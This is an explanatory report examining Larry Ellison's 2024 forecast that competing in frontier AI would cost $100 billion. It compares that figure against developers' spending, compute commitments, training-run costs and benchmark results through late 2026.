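# Larry Ellison's 2024 forecast that competing in frontier AI would cost $100 billion

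## What did Ellison say, and what does the $100 billion measure?

In September 2024 Larry Ellison, the co-founder and chairman of the American software company Oracle, forecast that anyone who wanted to compete in frontier artificial intelligence would need about $100 billion over the next few years. He expected only a handful of companies to manage it. He gave two versions of the forecast in one week, with different deadlines, and did not spell out in either what the money would pay for. Some press reports nevertheless described the sum as the cost of training a single AI model.

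A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models, whether or not they own the computers. A developer produces a model in a training run, one very large computation in which the model learns from data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that the main phase of training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and often lasts months. Developers do many smaller experiments before the run, and the computing for experiments and training runs together is called R&D compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests.

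Oracle, best known for its databases, also builds data centres and rents out the computers in them, including to AI developers. These developers mainly want graphics processing units (GPUs), the Nvidia chips used for most AI training. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A developer that rents has little capital expenditure and pays a fee instead, often under a contract that reserves capacity years ahead. Such a contract is a compute commitment, meaning that the developer has promised the money but not yet spent it. Oracle reports its side of these contracts as "remaining performance obligations", which Fortune (2025) explains as the value of signed contracts for services that Oracle has still to deliver.

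### Two statements in one week

On 9 September 2024, Oracle announced its quarterly results and took questions from analysts on a call. In the transcript, *ORCL Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan raised the common worry that the boom in demand for computing might be a bubble if the industry moved from training models, which takes a great deal of computing, to using them, which might take less.

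Ellison disagreed. He thought the race to build a better neural network would go on forever and that the cost would become "astronomical". People, he said, think of training as sending a child to college for four years, after which the child goes to work. He began a sentence about gigawatt and multi-gigawatt data centres (a gigawatt is a billion watts, here the electrical power a site can draw), broke off, and put "the entry price for a real frontier model" at about $100 billion. He then repeated the figure, adding the period "over the next four, five years". MarketBeat's *Oracle Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* gives the same figure and period as the other transcript, but has "around" in place of the first "about".

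He declined to list who could build such a model. He also expected a great many "very, very specialized" models, such as medical systems that look for cancer in biopsy slides or CAT scans, trained on millions of slides and not much else. He gave no price for these, though the contrast with frontier models only makes sense if they cost far less. At the frontier, he expected a battle among "a handful of companies and maybe one nation state" that would last at least five years and probably nearer ten. Moments later he mentioned that Oracle planned a data centre of more than a gigawatt, powered by three small nuclear reactors.

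Three days after the call, Oracle held its annual meeting for financial analysts, where Ellison answered questions for an hour and a quarter, according to the published programme (Oracle, 2024). In *Larry Ellison and Elon Musk ‘begged’ Nvidia’s Jensen Huang for more GPUs*, Gerut (2024) quotes him asking the room what it costs to build a frontier model "over the next three years" and answering $100 billion: "That's going to get you in the game." He again thought that few companies and countries would take part. He compared the contest to a Formula One race, with three people on the podium and really only one winner.

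So the sum stayed the same while the time to spend it shrank by a year or two. The shorter period ends in September 2027 and the longer one between September 2028 and September 2029. As of early December 2026, about 27 months in, neither has ended, so checking the forecast now requires estimating how much of the $100 billion should already have been spent. That depends on how fast spending grows. The last column below assumes that spending doubles each year and is spread evenly within each year.

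| Window | Closes | Spent by December 2026, at an even pace | Spent by December 2026, if spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | September 2027 | $75 billion | $57 billion |
| Four years | September 2028 | $56 billion | $27 billion |
| Five years | September 2029 | $45 billion | $13 billion |

In the four-year row, for example, spending doubles each year, so the $100 billion divides into 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 parts of $6.7 billion each. Spending over the first two and a quarter years comes to four of those parts, or $27 billion. A developer that had spent $30 billion by now would therefore be well behind the three-year version of the forecast and on course for the four-year one.

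### Four things the sum could be

Deciding what to count is much harder than working out the dates, because at least four quantities could fit what Ellison said, and they differ by a factor of twenty or more.

The most literal reading of Ellison's figure is the cost of the single training run that produces a frontier model. On this reading, the forecast is right if a run costs at or near $100 billion before the window closes, and wrong if the best models of 2028 or 2029 still come from runs costing a few billion dollars. A run would need an enormous amount of equipment to cost $100 billion, because it occupies its machines for months and the machines last for years. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said on the September call that the company had just raised the estimated life of its servers from five years to six. Suppose a $100 billion data centre wears out evenly over six years.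 A three-month run would then use up about $4 billion of its value, before electricity and salaries. For equipment costs alone to reach $100 billion, a run of that length would need about $2.4 trillion worth of machines.

A measure that the forecast could meet more easily is one developer's total spending over the window, including experiments, training runs, staff and inference. Company accounts would provide the evidence. If every developer at the frontier when the window closes has spent about $100 billion, that would support the forecast, but it wouldn't show that they had to spend that much. The cost of entry is a minimum. Three rich companies that each spend $150 billion wouldn't show that the minimum is $100 billion, whereas one newcomer that reaches the frontier on $10 billion would show that it is lower. Total spending also includes the large inference bills of developers with hundreds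 of millions of users, which bring in revenue and result from success rather than being part of the cost of entry. For developers that publish the split, R&D compute plus salaries is closer to that cost.

The sum could also be the capital cost of the data centres and chips that a developer uses, whoever owns them. One could test the forecast on this reading by adding up the capital expenditure on the sites where a developer trains and runs its models. A frontier model built with data centres and chips that cost far less would refute it. The total is hard to calculate because the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build for thousands of customers, and only part of their spending is for any one developer. Ownership can also be complicated. In late 2024 the data-centre trade publication DCD described a one-gigawatt site in Texas, intended for OpenAI,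 that Crusoe was building, Oracle was to use and Microsoft was to lease.

The last measure is compute commitments, the sums a developer has promised under contract. This is the loosest of the four tests because a developer can pass it just by signing a contract. A single deal can be enough, since a Fortune headline put OpenAI's agreement with Oracle in September 2025 at $300 billion. It would count against this reading if developers reached and stayed at the frontier with far smaller commitments. But commitments depend on future revenue, and the developer may be unable to pay. Ma (2026) quotes Amodei on why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of computing from mid-2027. He said that the world cannot produce that much, and that a buyer would "go bankrupt" if the very powerful AI needed to justify the purchase came a year later than planned.

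These quantities overlap, so adding them together counts the same money more than once. Suppose a builder spends $40 billion on a data centre full of chips, and a developer rents all of it for five years at $10 billion a year, or $50 billion in total. The rent repays the builder's $40 billion, and the remaining $10 billion covers electricity, staff and profit. The true total is therefore $50 billion. Adding the builder's spending to the developer's rent gives $90 billion, and counting the full value of the rental contract as a third item raises the figure to $140 billion.

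The reported cost also depends on the date. After three years, the builder has spent $40 billion, and the developer has paid $30 billion of its $50 billion contract, with $20 billion still to pay. Each number is correct, and a headline writer could use any of them as the cost of the developer's computing.

### What the wording supports

Ellison came to the figure through a discussion of gigawatt data centres, spread it over several years, and applied it to anyone who wants "to play in that game". He seems to mean what one competitor must spend, or have others spend on its behalf, to stay in the race for the whole period, mostly on data centres and chips. His wording could describe a developer's total spending about as well as the cost of its infrastructure, and he may not have separated the two. The money is a construction cost to a data centre's owner and rent to its tenant. Nothing he said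 suggests he was adding up signed contracts.

Some of Ellison's wording supports the single-training-run reading. In his prepared remarks on the same call, he said that staying competitive in the race to build "just one" of the most powerful neural networks took acres of Nvidia chips, and at the analyst meeting he asked about the cost of "a frontier model", in the singular. But a training run does not last four or five years. His whole reply to Murphy was also that training never finishes, and it would be strange to price an endless series of runs as a single run.

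Reporters described the figure differently. Evans (2024), in *Oracle Shocker*, stayed close to the call, describing an entry cost for advanced models and quoting Ellison's period of four or five years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk and Larry Ellison begged Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reported that frontier models of the next three years would cost $100 billion to train, and attributed the remark to the earnings call, where Ellison had said four or five years. AsianFin's *Oracle Chairman Predicts $100 Billion Entry Barrier for Cutting-Edge AI Models* gave the period as a decade, but Ellison used ten years only as the outer limit for the battle between companies, not for the $100 billion. A reader who saw only the Tom's Hardware version would conclude that the forecast fails if no single training run costs close to $100 billion, which is a much stronger claim than Ellison made on the call.

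### A seller's forecast, and a buyer's

Ellison had a large financial interest in being believed. That day, Oracle (2024) announced 42 new contracts for GPU computing worth $3 billion and a record $99 billion of remaining performance obligations. Fortune (2024) had reported in June that he owned more than 40% of the company. Murphy had in effect asked whether Oracle's customers would stop buying, and a forecast of $100 billion per competitor strongly implied that they would not. Oracle would not have to spend that much itself. Analysts who covered its conference that week noted in SiliconANGLE's *It’s Larry’s world. We just live in it* (2024) that it had chosen not to concentrate on building its own large language models.

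Ellison's financial interest has grown since then. *Oracle's blockbuster earnings swell Larry Ellison's fortune by $100 billion* (Condon, 2025) reported that one set of results in September 2025 made him $100 billion richer within half an hour. *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026) put Oracle's remaining performance obligations at $638 billion by the end of May 2026. His emphasis has also shifted. *Larry Ellison Says AI Race Will be Led by Those with Access* (IBTimes UK) reported that he argued on a December 2025 call that the leading models were becoming a commodity because they all learn from the same public data, and that companies' private data would decide the race. Oracle's oldest line of business is databases that hold private data.

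All this is reason to distrust what Ellison chose to emphasize, and perhaps the roundness of the number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. A supplier negotiating with several developers at once learns what they plan to buy well before the public does, and Ellison had just spent a quarter in such negotiations. It is also not obviously in a supplier's interest to advertise that its market has only a handful of buyers, since losing one would hurt the supplier's business.

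A buyer of computing gave similar figures that year, which also supports Ellison's case. Unlike Ellison's forecast, Amodei's were explicitly about training from the start. According to The Decoder, he expected in April 2024 that the cost of training a large language model would rise from about $100 million to as much as $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. By June, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), he said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion and that $10 billion or $100 billion would follow in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". According to ITPro, his interviewer, Nicolai Tangen, remarked that not many could take part in such a race. Anthropic had by then raised a little over $8 billion in total, less than the cost of one of the $10 billion runs that Amodei thought might start the following year. Amodei also had an interest in giving high figures,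 since Anthropic had to persuade investors that it needed billions.

In November 2024 Amodei switched to forecasting the cost of clusters, which are large groups of chips wired together to work on one computation. DCD quotes him as guessing that most frontier developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, give or take a factor of three, and would pass $10 billion in 2026. He thought they would aim to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Each cluster would serve many training runs. Of Amodei's forecasts that year, this one is the closest to what Ellison had told the analysts.

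## How much have the leading developers spent since 2024?

OpenAI has probably spent more than $100 billion since Ellison made his forecast in September 2024. Anthropic has spent about $61 billion and, at its latest pace, will pass $100 billion by the end of June 2027. Both would then have reached Ellison's figure within the shorter of his two periods, which ends in September 2027. But these totals cover all the companies' spending, including what they spend on serving users and on sales. On research and development alone, OpenAI has probably spent about $60 billion and Anthropic about $35 billion.

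Much larger numbers appear in the news because reporters also count money that developers have raised or promised to spend. Anthropic has raised more than $240 billion and has agreed to pay about $900 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. The table covers only money already spent.

| Company | Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Operating costs | $12.7 billion | $34.5 billion, January to September |
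| Anthropic | Computing (part of the row above) | $7.3 billion | $18.8 billion, January to September |
| OpenAI | Operating costs in 2025, estimated payments in 2026 | $34 billion | About $80 billion, full year |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | Capital expenditure | About $410 billion | Up to about $740 billion, planned |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Operating costs cover what a company used during the year, including rent for other companies' machines, while capital expenditure pays for assets used over several years. The four companies also devote much of their capital expenditure to things other than frontier models.

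### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders relied on leaks about Anthropic's spending until the company published its accounts in a prospectus, which it had to do before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion by adding a leaked projection of its loss to its revenue. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed a Reuters account of a draft prospectus in which Anthropic reported a higher figure, $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025. Computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that, three times as much as in 2024.

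In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Adding the first-half costs to Epoch AI's older estimate for 2025 gives about $27 billion over eighteen months, or roughly a quarter of Ellison's $100 billion. Using the prospectus figure for 2025 instead brings the total closer to $30 billion.

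Anthropic's costs in the third quarter exceeded those of the whole first half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion, which, with the $567 million operating loss, implies costs of $17.5 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. These quarterly figures are unaudited.

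Anthropic's costs from January 2025 to September 2026 therefore come to about $47 billion. It probably spent a little over $1 billion more between Ellison's forecast and the end of 2024. Its costs for the whole of 2024 were about $3.4 billion, based on the revenue of $386 million and operating loss of $2.98 billion reported in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus (Parekh, 2026). If Anthropic has kept spending at its third-quarter rate since September, its total by early December is about $61 billion.

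That is slightly more than the $57 billion a developer would have spent by now if its spending doubled every year and reached a total of $100 billion in three years. Anthropic's spending has grown much faster than that, since its costs in the first nine months of 2026 were nearly three times those for all of 2025.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's spending passes $100 billion in late June 2027, but it could happen sooner. Payments of $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and almost all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing and infrastructure. Its other costs, excluding the donations, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. If both continue at an even rate, the total reaches $100 billion in April. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed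 and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly revenue growth had fallen from about 144% to 47%, and slower growth may lead Anthropic to rent fewer expensive machines at short notice.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the same six months. That cannot all be computing, because Anthropic's entire computing bill was $8.945 billion. The figure is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries, which would make it about 57% of first-half costs. If that share held throughout, Anthropic has spent about $35 billion on research and development since September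 2024.

### Losses and cash burn

Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of its spending. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is three times its operating costs for the period, because $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment.

Some of Anthropic's investors had bought convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's estimated value rises, the shares these investors stand to receive are worth more, and Anthropic must record the increase as an expense even though it pays no cash. The loss is large because investors think Anthropic is worth much more than before. Dina reported that a charge of this kind also made up about $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss in 2025.

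OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, but its operating loss was only $20.9 billion, according to figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The other $39.5 billion arose outside its operations, probably for similar reasons, and does not measure the cost of building a model.

Cash burn has the opposite fault. It is the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts, so it leaves out any spending that customers have paid for. A developer that takes in $50 billion and pays out $60 billion burns only $10 billion. Sacra, a research firm, put Anthropic's cash flow from operations at plus $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026. On that measure, Anthropic burned no cash in running the business, though its operating costs for the period were $34.5 billion.

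The same difference explains why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company "has spent very little money", since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. That is true of investors' money, but customers had paid for most of the rest of its spending. Anthropic had also raised $110.8 billion of the total in the first half of 2026, as Parekh notes, and had had little time to spend it. The share sale in November then brought in more than $100 billion. Ellison's forecast was about the cost of competing, which a developer has to pay whether the money comes from shareholders or customers.

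### When did OpenAI pass $100 billion?

OpenAI is still private, and its accounts have reached the public through leaks. Stan (2026) relayed the Financial Times' figures for 2025 in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. OpenAI spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. Its revenue was $13 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of this spending went to Microsoft.

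*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion, so it should pay out roughly $80 billion that year. This is approximate because customers don't always pay in the period when a company records the revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which implies costs of about $23.5 billion.

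An estimate of the date needs two more assumptions. One is that OpenAI spent $4 billion between Ellison's forecast and the end of 2024, or a little over $1 billion a month, compared with an average of $2.8 billion a month in 2025. The other is that it will spend $26 billion in the last quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the third. The year's $80 billion then leaves about $30 billion for the first half, and the running total goes as follows:

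- $38 billion at the end of 2025
- $68 billion at the end of June 2026
- $92 billion at the end of September 2026
- $100 billion around the end of October 2026

The figure for the first half of 2026 is the least certain. Even if OpenAI spent only $17 billion in those six months, no more than in an average half of 2025, and its spending has stayed flat since the third quarter, it would still pass $100 billion before the end of December. The exact month is uncertain, but OpenAI will almost certainly reach that total in 2026, well before the three years are up.

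Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, close to Anthropic's share. Applying that percentage to the whole period puts OpenAI's research and development spending at about $60 billion by early December 2026. For 2027, OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion, slightly less than in 2026. That implies total spending of about $145 billion, four-fifths more than in 2026. If the research share stayed the same, cumulative research and development spending would pass $100 billion around the middle of 2027. That depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue in a year and raising the $40 billion that revenue wouldn't cover. It closed a $122 billion funding round earlier in 2026, but Dina reported in December that it was having trouble completing a $20 billion one.

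### Money promised

Counts of Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion in September 2026 to about $900 billion in November, partly because of new contracts and partly because the counts included different things.

The $518 billion figure came from the draft prospectus and covered Anthropic's spending with six partners over about a decade. Dina reported that the largest item was $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, a chip company. Google and Amazon were each due about $110 billion. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the total or had to pay it regardless of usage. By late October, Mowshowitz and Parekh both put the total at roughly $800 billion.

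Two changes would account for more than half of the difference. In the draft, Anthropic had agreements to buy up to $84.5 billion of computing from xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. By October, those deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic had also begun to sign leases for data centres dedicated to its use, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Forlini's total was only $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

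The November total is higher again partly because it includes leases that have not started and contracts Anthropic signed after 30 September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or carries a right to terminate. That leaves about $680 billion that is harder to get out of. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in contracts that don't fix a dollar amount. The latest version of the prospectus that includes a figure lists $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

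If Ellison's $100 billion meant compute commitments, Anthropic has committed about nine times that amount. This is weak support for his forecast, because much of the money is due long after the period his forecast covers. The payments due soon are better evidence. Anthropic's computing costs from September 2024 to September 2026 were about $27 billion, and another $70.7 billion is due over the following twelve months, for a total of about $98 billion by September 2027. Some of those payments may be for equipment that Anthropic will use later, but the total is close to Ellison's figure and excludes salaries and marketing.

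OpenAI's best-known large figure, $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, is a projection rather than a commitment. It comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares it with the $600 billion that OpenAI had given investors in February and warns that the two may not cover the same things. In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the five years, less than it had projected in May. Its expected cash burn could fall while its computing bill rose because partners were financing much of the construction and OpenAI was counting on revenue of $350 billion in 2030.

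### Data centres and chips

The $100 billion might instead mean the price of the data centres and chips that one developer uses. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its accounts don't give this figure, but one can estimate it from the rent. Its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. If half of this repays the cost of buildings and machines that last five years, Anthropic is using about $99 billion worth of equipment. The other half would cover electricity, staff, the supplier's profit and the extra price of short-notice rental. If only a third of the rent repays equipment, the estimate drops to $66 billion. By this measure, too, Anthropic is probably at or approaching Ellison's figure, though some of the equipment serves customers.

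Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware put their combined capital expenditure for 2025 at about $410 billion. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At those levels, each would spend more than $100 billion in a single year.

Only part of this spending went to frontier models. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Meta uses AI chips to choose advertisements and rank posts, and Alphabet needs them for its search engine. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also rent out computing to other businesses, including developers they compete with. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to those three companies and SpaceX, by Kahn's count. Adding Microsoft's capital expenditure to OpenAI's costs would double-count the chips that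 OpenAI rents from Microsoft. Google has invested in Anthropic, sells it computing and buys its models, as Forlini notes, so some of Google's investment may return to it as rent.

However, each of the four could reach Ellison's figure by devoting a small share of its spending to frontier models. At its planned 2026 rate, Alphabet would spend $820 billion over four years, and $100 billion would be about an eighth of that. For Meta, it would be about a sixth. The real shares would have to be somewhat higher because both companies spent less in 2025, but they would still be small for companies that have made frontier AI a priority.

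SpaceX's AI equipment is a poor guide to the cost of developing Grok, xAI's own model, because it includes machines that train and run Claude. SpaceX owns those Nvidia GPUs but has agreed to rent them to Anthropic in the deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

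## Can a company reach the frontier for much less?

A company can train a frontier model for well under $1 billion, and sometimes for less than $200 million. But the training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research, and the companies known to have spent only a few hundred million dollars a year are still well behind the leaders.

### The price of one training run

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

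Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into dollars. It divides the number of operations by the useful speed of a chip, which gives the chip-hours, and multiplies those by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the useful speed is lower. At 40% of the maximum, the sum goes as follows:

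- 10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

About 32,000 chips could do this in three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so such a run would have used less than 3% of that capacity.

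The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and, for the main phase of training, 15% to 35% of the chips' maximum speed. Their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so 40% is a little optimistic. Within their ranges, the run costs between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently. If the whole run went at 5% of maximum speed and the rent were $3, it would cost $1.7 billion, and even at 1%, the lowest figure they use, it would cost $8.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in rents at about 30% by May 2026, which would increase the $140 million estimate to about $180 million. But newer chips do more work per dollar, and lower-precision arithmetic can cut the cost by about a third.

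Kaplan said "most," so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, said that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. He guesses that Fable 5 took about three times that much, and that the next, bigger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about fifteen times that much. At the prices above, they would cost $420 million and $2.1 billion. Nesov is an outsider, though, and has just had to lower his earlier guesses. Other developers may also pay more for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data.

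These figures are far below $100 billion, and also far below the $10 billion that Amodei thought a run might cost by now. At $2 an hour, a $100 billion run would use about 7 × 10^28 operations, about 700 times Kaplan's figure. If Ellison meant the cost of a single run, his forecast is on course to be too high by a factor of at least ten, and more likely hundreds.

### What comes before the run

Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 equals $140 million every 31 hours. Excluding the cost of serving customers, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Ten runs at $140 million each would cost less than a quarter of that.

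Most of the rest pays for working out how to do the run. Researchers try ideas on small models, then on larger ones, and drop most of them. They also use existing models to write training material for new ones, and train some models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu measured how much of the R&D compute budget this work takes at three companies.

For two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the total from documents both companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They then listed the models each company had released, estimated the operations in each final run, and converted these into dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for a model's research some months before releasing it, they compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. They repeated the calculation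 50,000 times with different values for rent and chip efficiency to see how much the result would change. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

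MiniMax's final-run share is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research done for them. The broad result doesn't depend on this estimate. At a large American developer and two small Chinese ones, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of R&D compute spending went to something other than the final runs of released models.

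The best-known claim that frontier AI is cheap also left this out. In early 2025, news reports said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built a rival to OpenAI's models for under $6 million. That figure, from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, was the cost of renting chips for the final run at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said in the report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of R&D compute as those in the table, a $6 million run would imply $27 million to $62 million of R&D compute.

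That is still cheap, but so was the comparable American run. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few weeks after the DeepSeek reports, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude's run therefore cost several times as much as DeepSeek's. Comparing DeepSeek's run with OpenAI's whole R&D compute budget for 2024 instead gives a gap of more than 800 times.

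### How close the smaller developers have come

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into its Intelligence Index. The scores below are from the version it introduced in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral scores are from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the company's comparison of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

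| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 33 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |

Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the leaders are now further ahead than the table shows.

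Z.ai is the best case for comparing spending with results. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's expenses for the first half of 2025 at $312 million, including $183 million for R&D compute and $72 million for staff. At that rate, Z.ai would have spent about $620 million for the year, compared with the $12.7 billion of expenses in Anthropic's accounts. Z.ai's best model now scores 26 points below Opus 5.5 and 4 below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models. Z.ai has probably increased its budget since selling shares, so reaching its score of 32 likely cost more than the 2025 rate implies. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and has no model in the comparison.

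The gap looks smaller when measured in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This result covers only cybersecurity, where Z.ai may be stronger than in other fields.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, poses the biggest challenge to Ellison's forecast. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is only four points behind Google's model and two ahead of Meta's. But Epoch AI's breakdown of spending covers only companies with enough public data, which excludes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the three is on Epoch AI's list of the five developers that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025, either. The fifth had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $11 billion, which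 is only a very loose upper limit on Moonshot's computing budget. If that budget is actually $1 billion or $2 billion, Kimi is the best evidence that $100 billion was too high.

How close Kimi is to the frontier also depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth on the previous version of the index, with a score of 55, three points behind the leader. The gap grew to 12 points when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version. Developers may have trained, deliberately or not, on material close to the old public tests, which would have inflated their scores. The new tests may also be harder in areas where Kimi is weak. It scores 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it beats every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. A developer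 with less money seems able to match the leaders on some tasks well before it matches them on most.

### Do efficiency gains lower the price of entry?

Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. If so, hundreds of companies will still be able to afford such a run. A follower can also save on research, because it needs to test fewer ideas once others have shown which ones work.

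More efficient training methods make it cheaper to match an earlier frontier model, but leaders use them too, so a follower that spends less is still behind. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. On his numbers, a follower using them could match Fable 5 for about $140 million instead of $420 million. But a developer that still spent $420 million would get a model that would have cost about $1.3 billion with the old methods.

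The leading companies also get the improvements first. Researchers find them by running experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies also don't release everything they build. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A follower that matched every product on the market would therefore still be behind what Anthropic uses internally.

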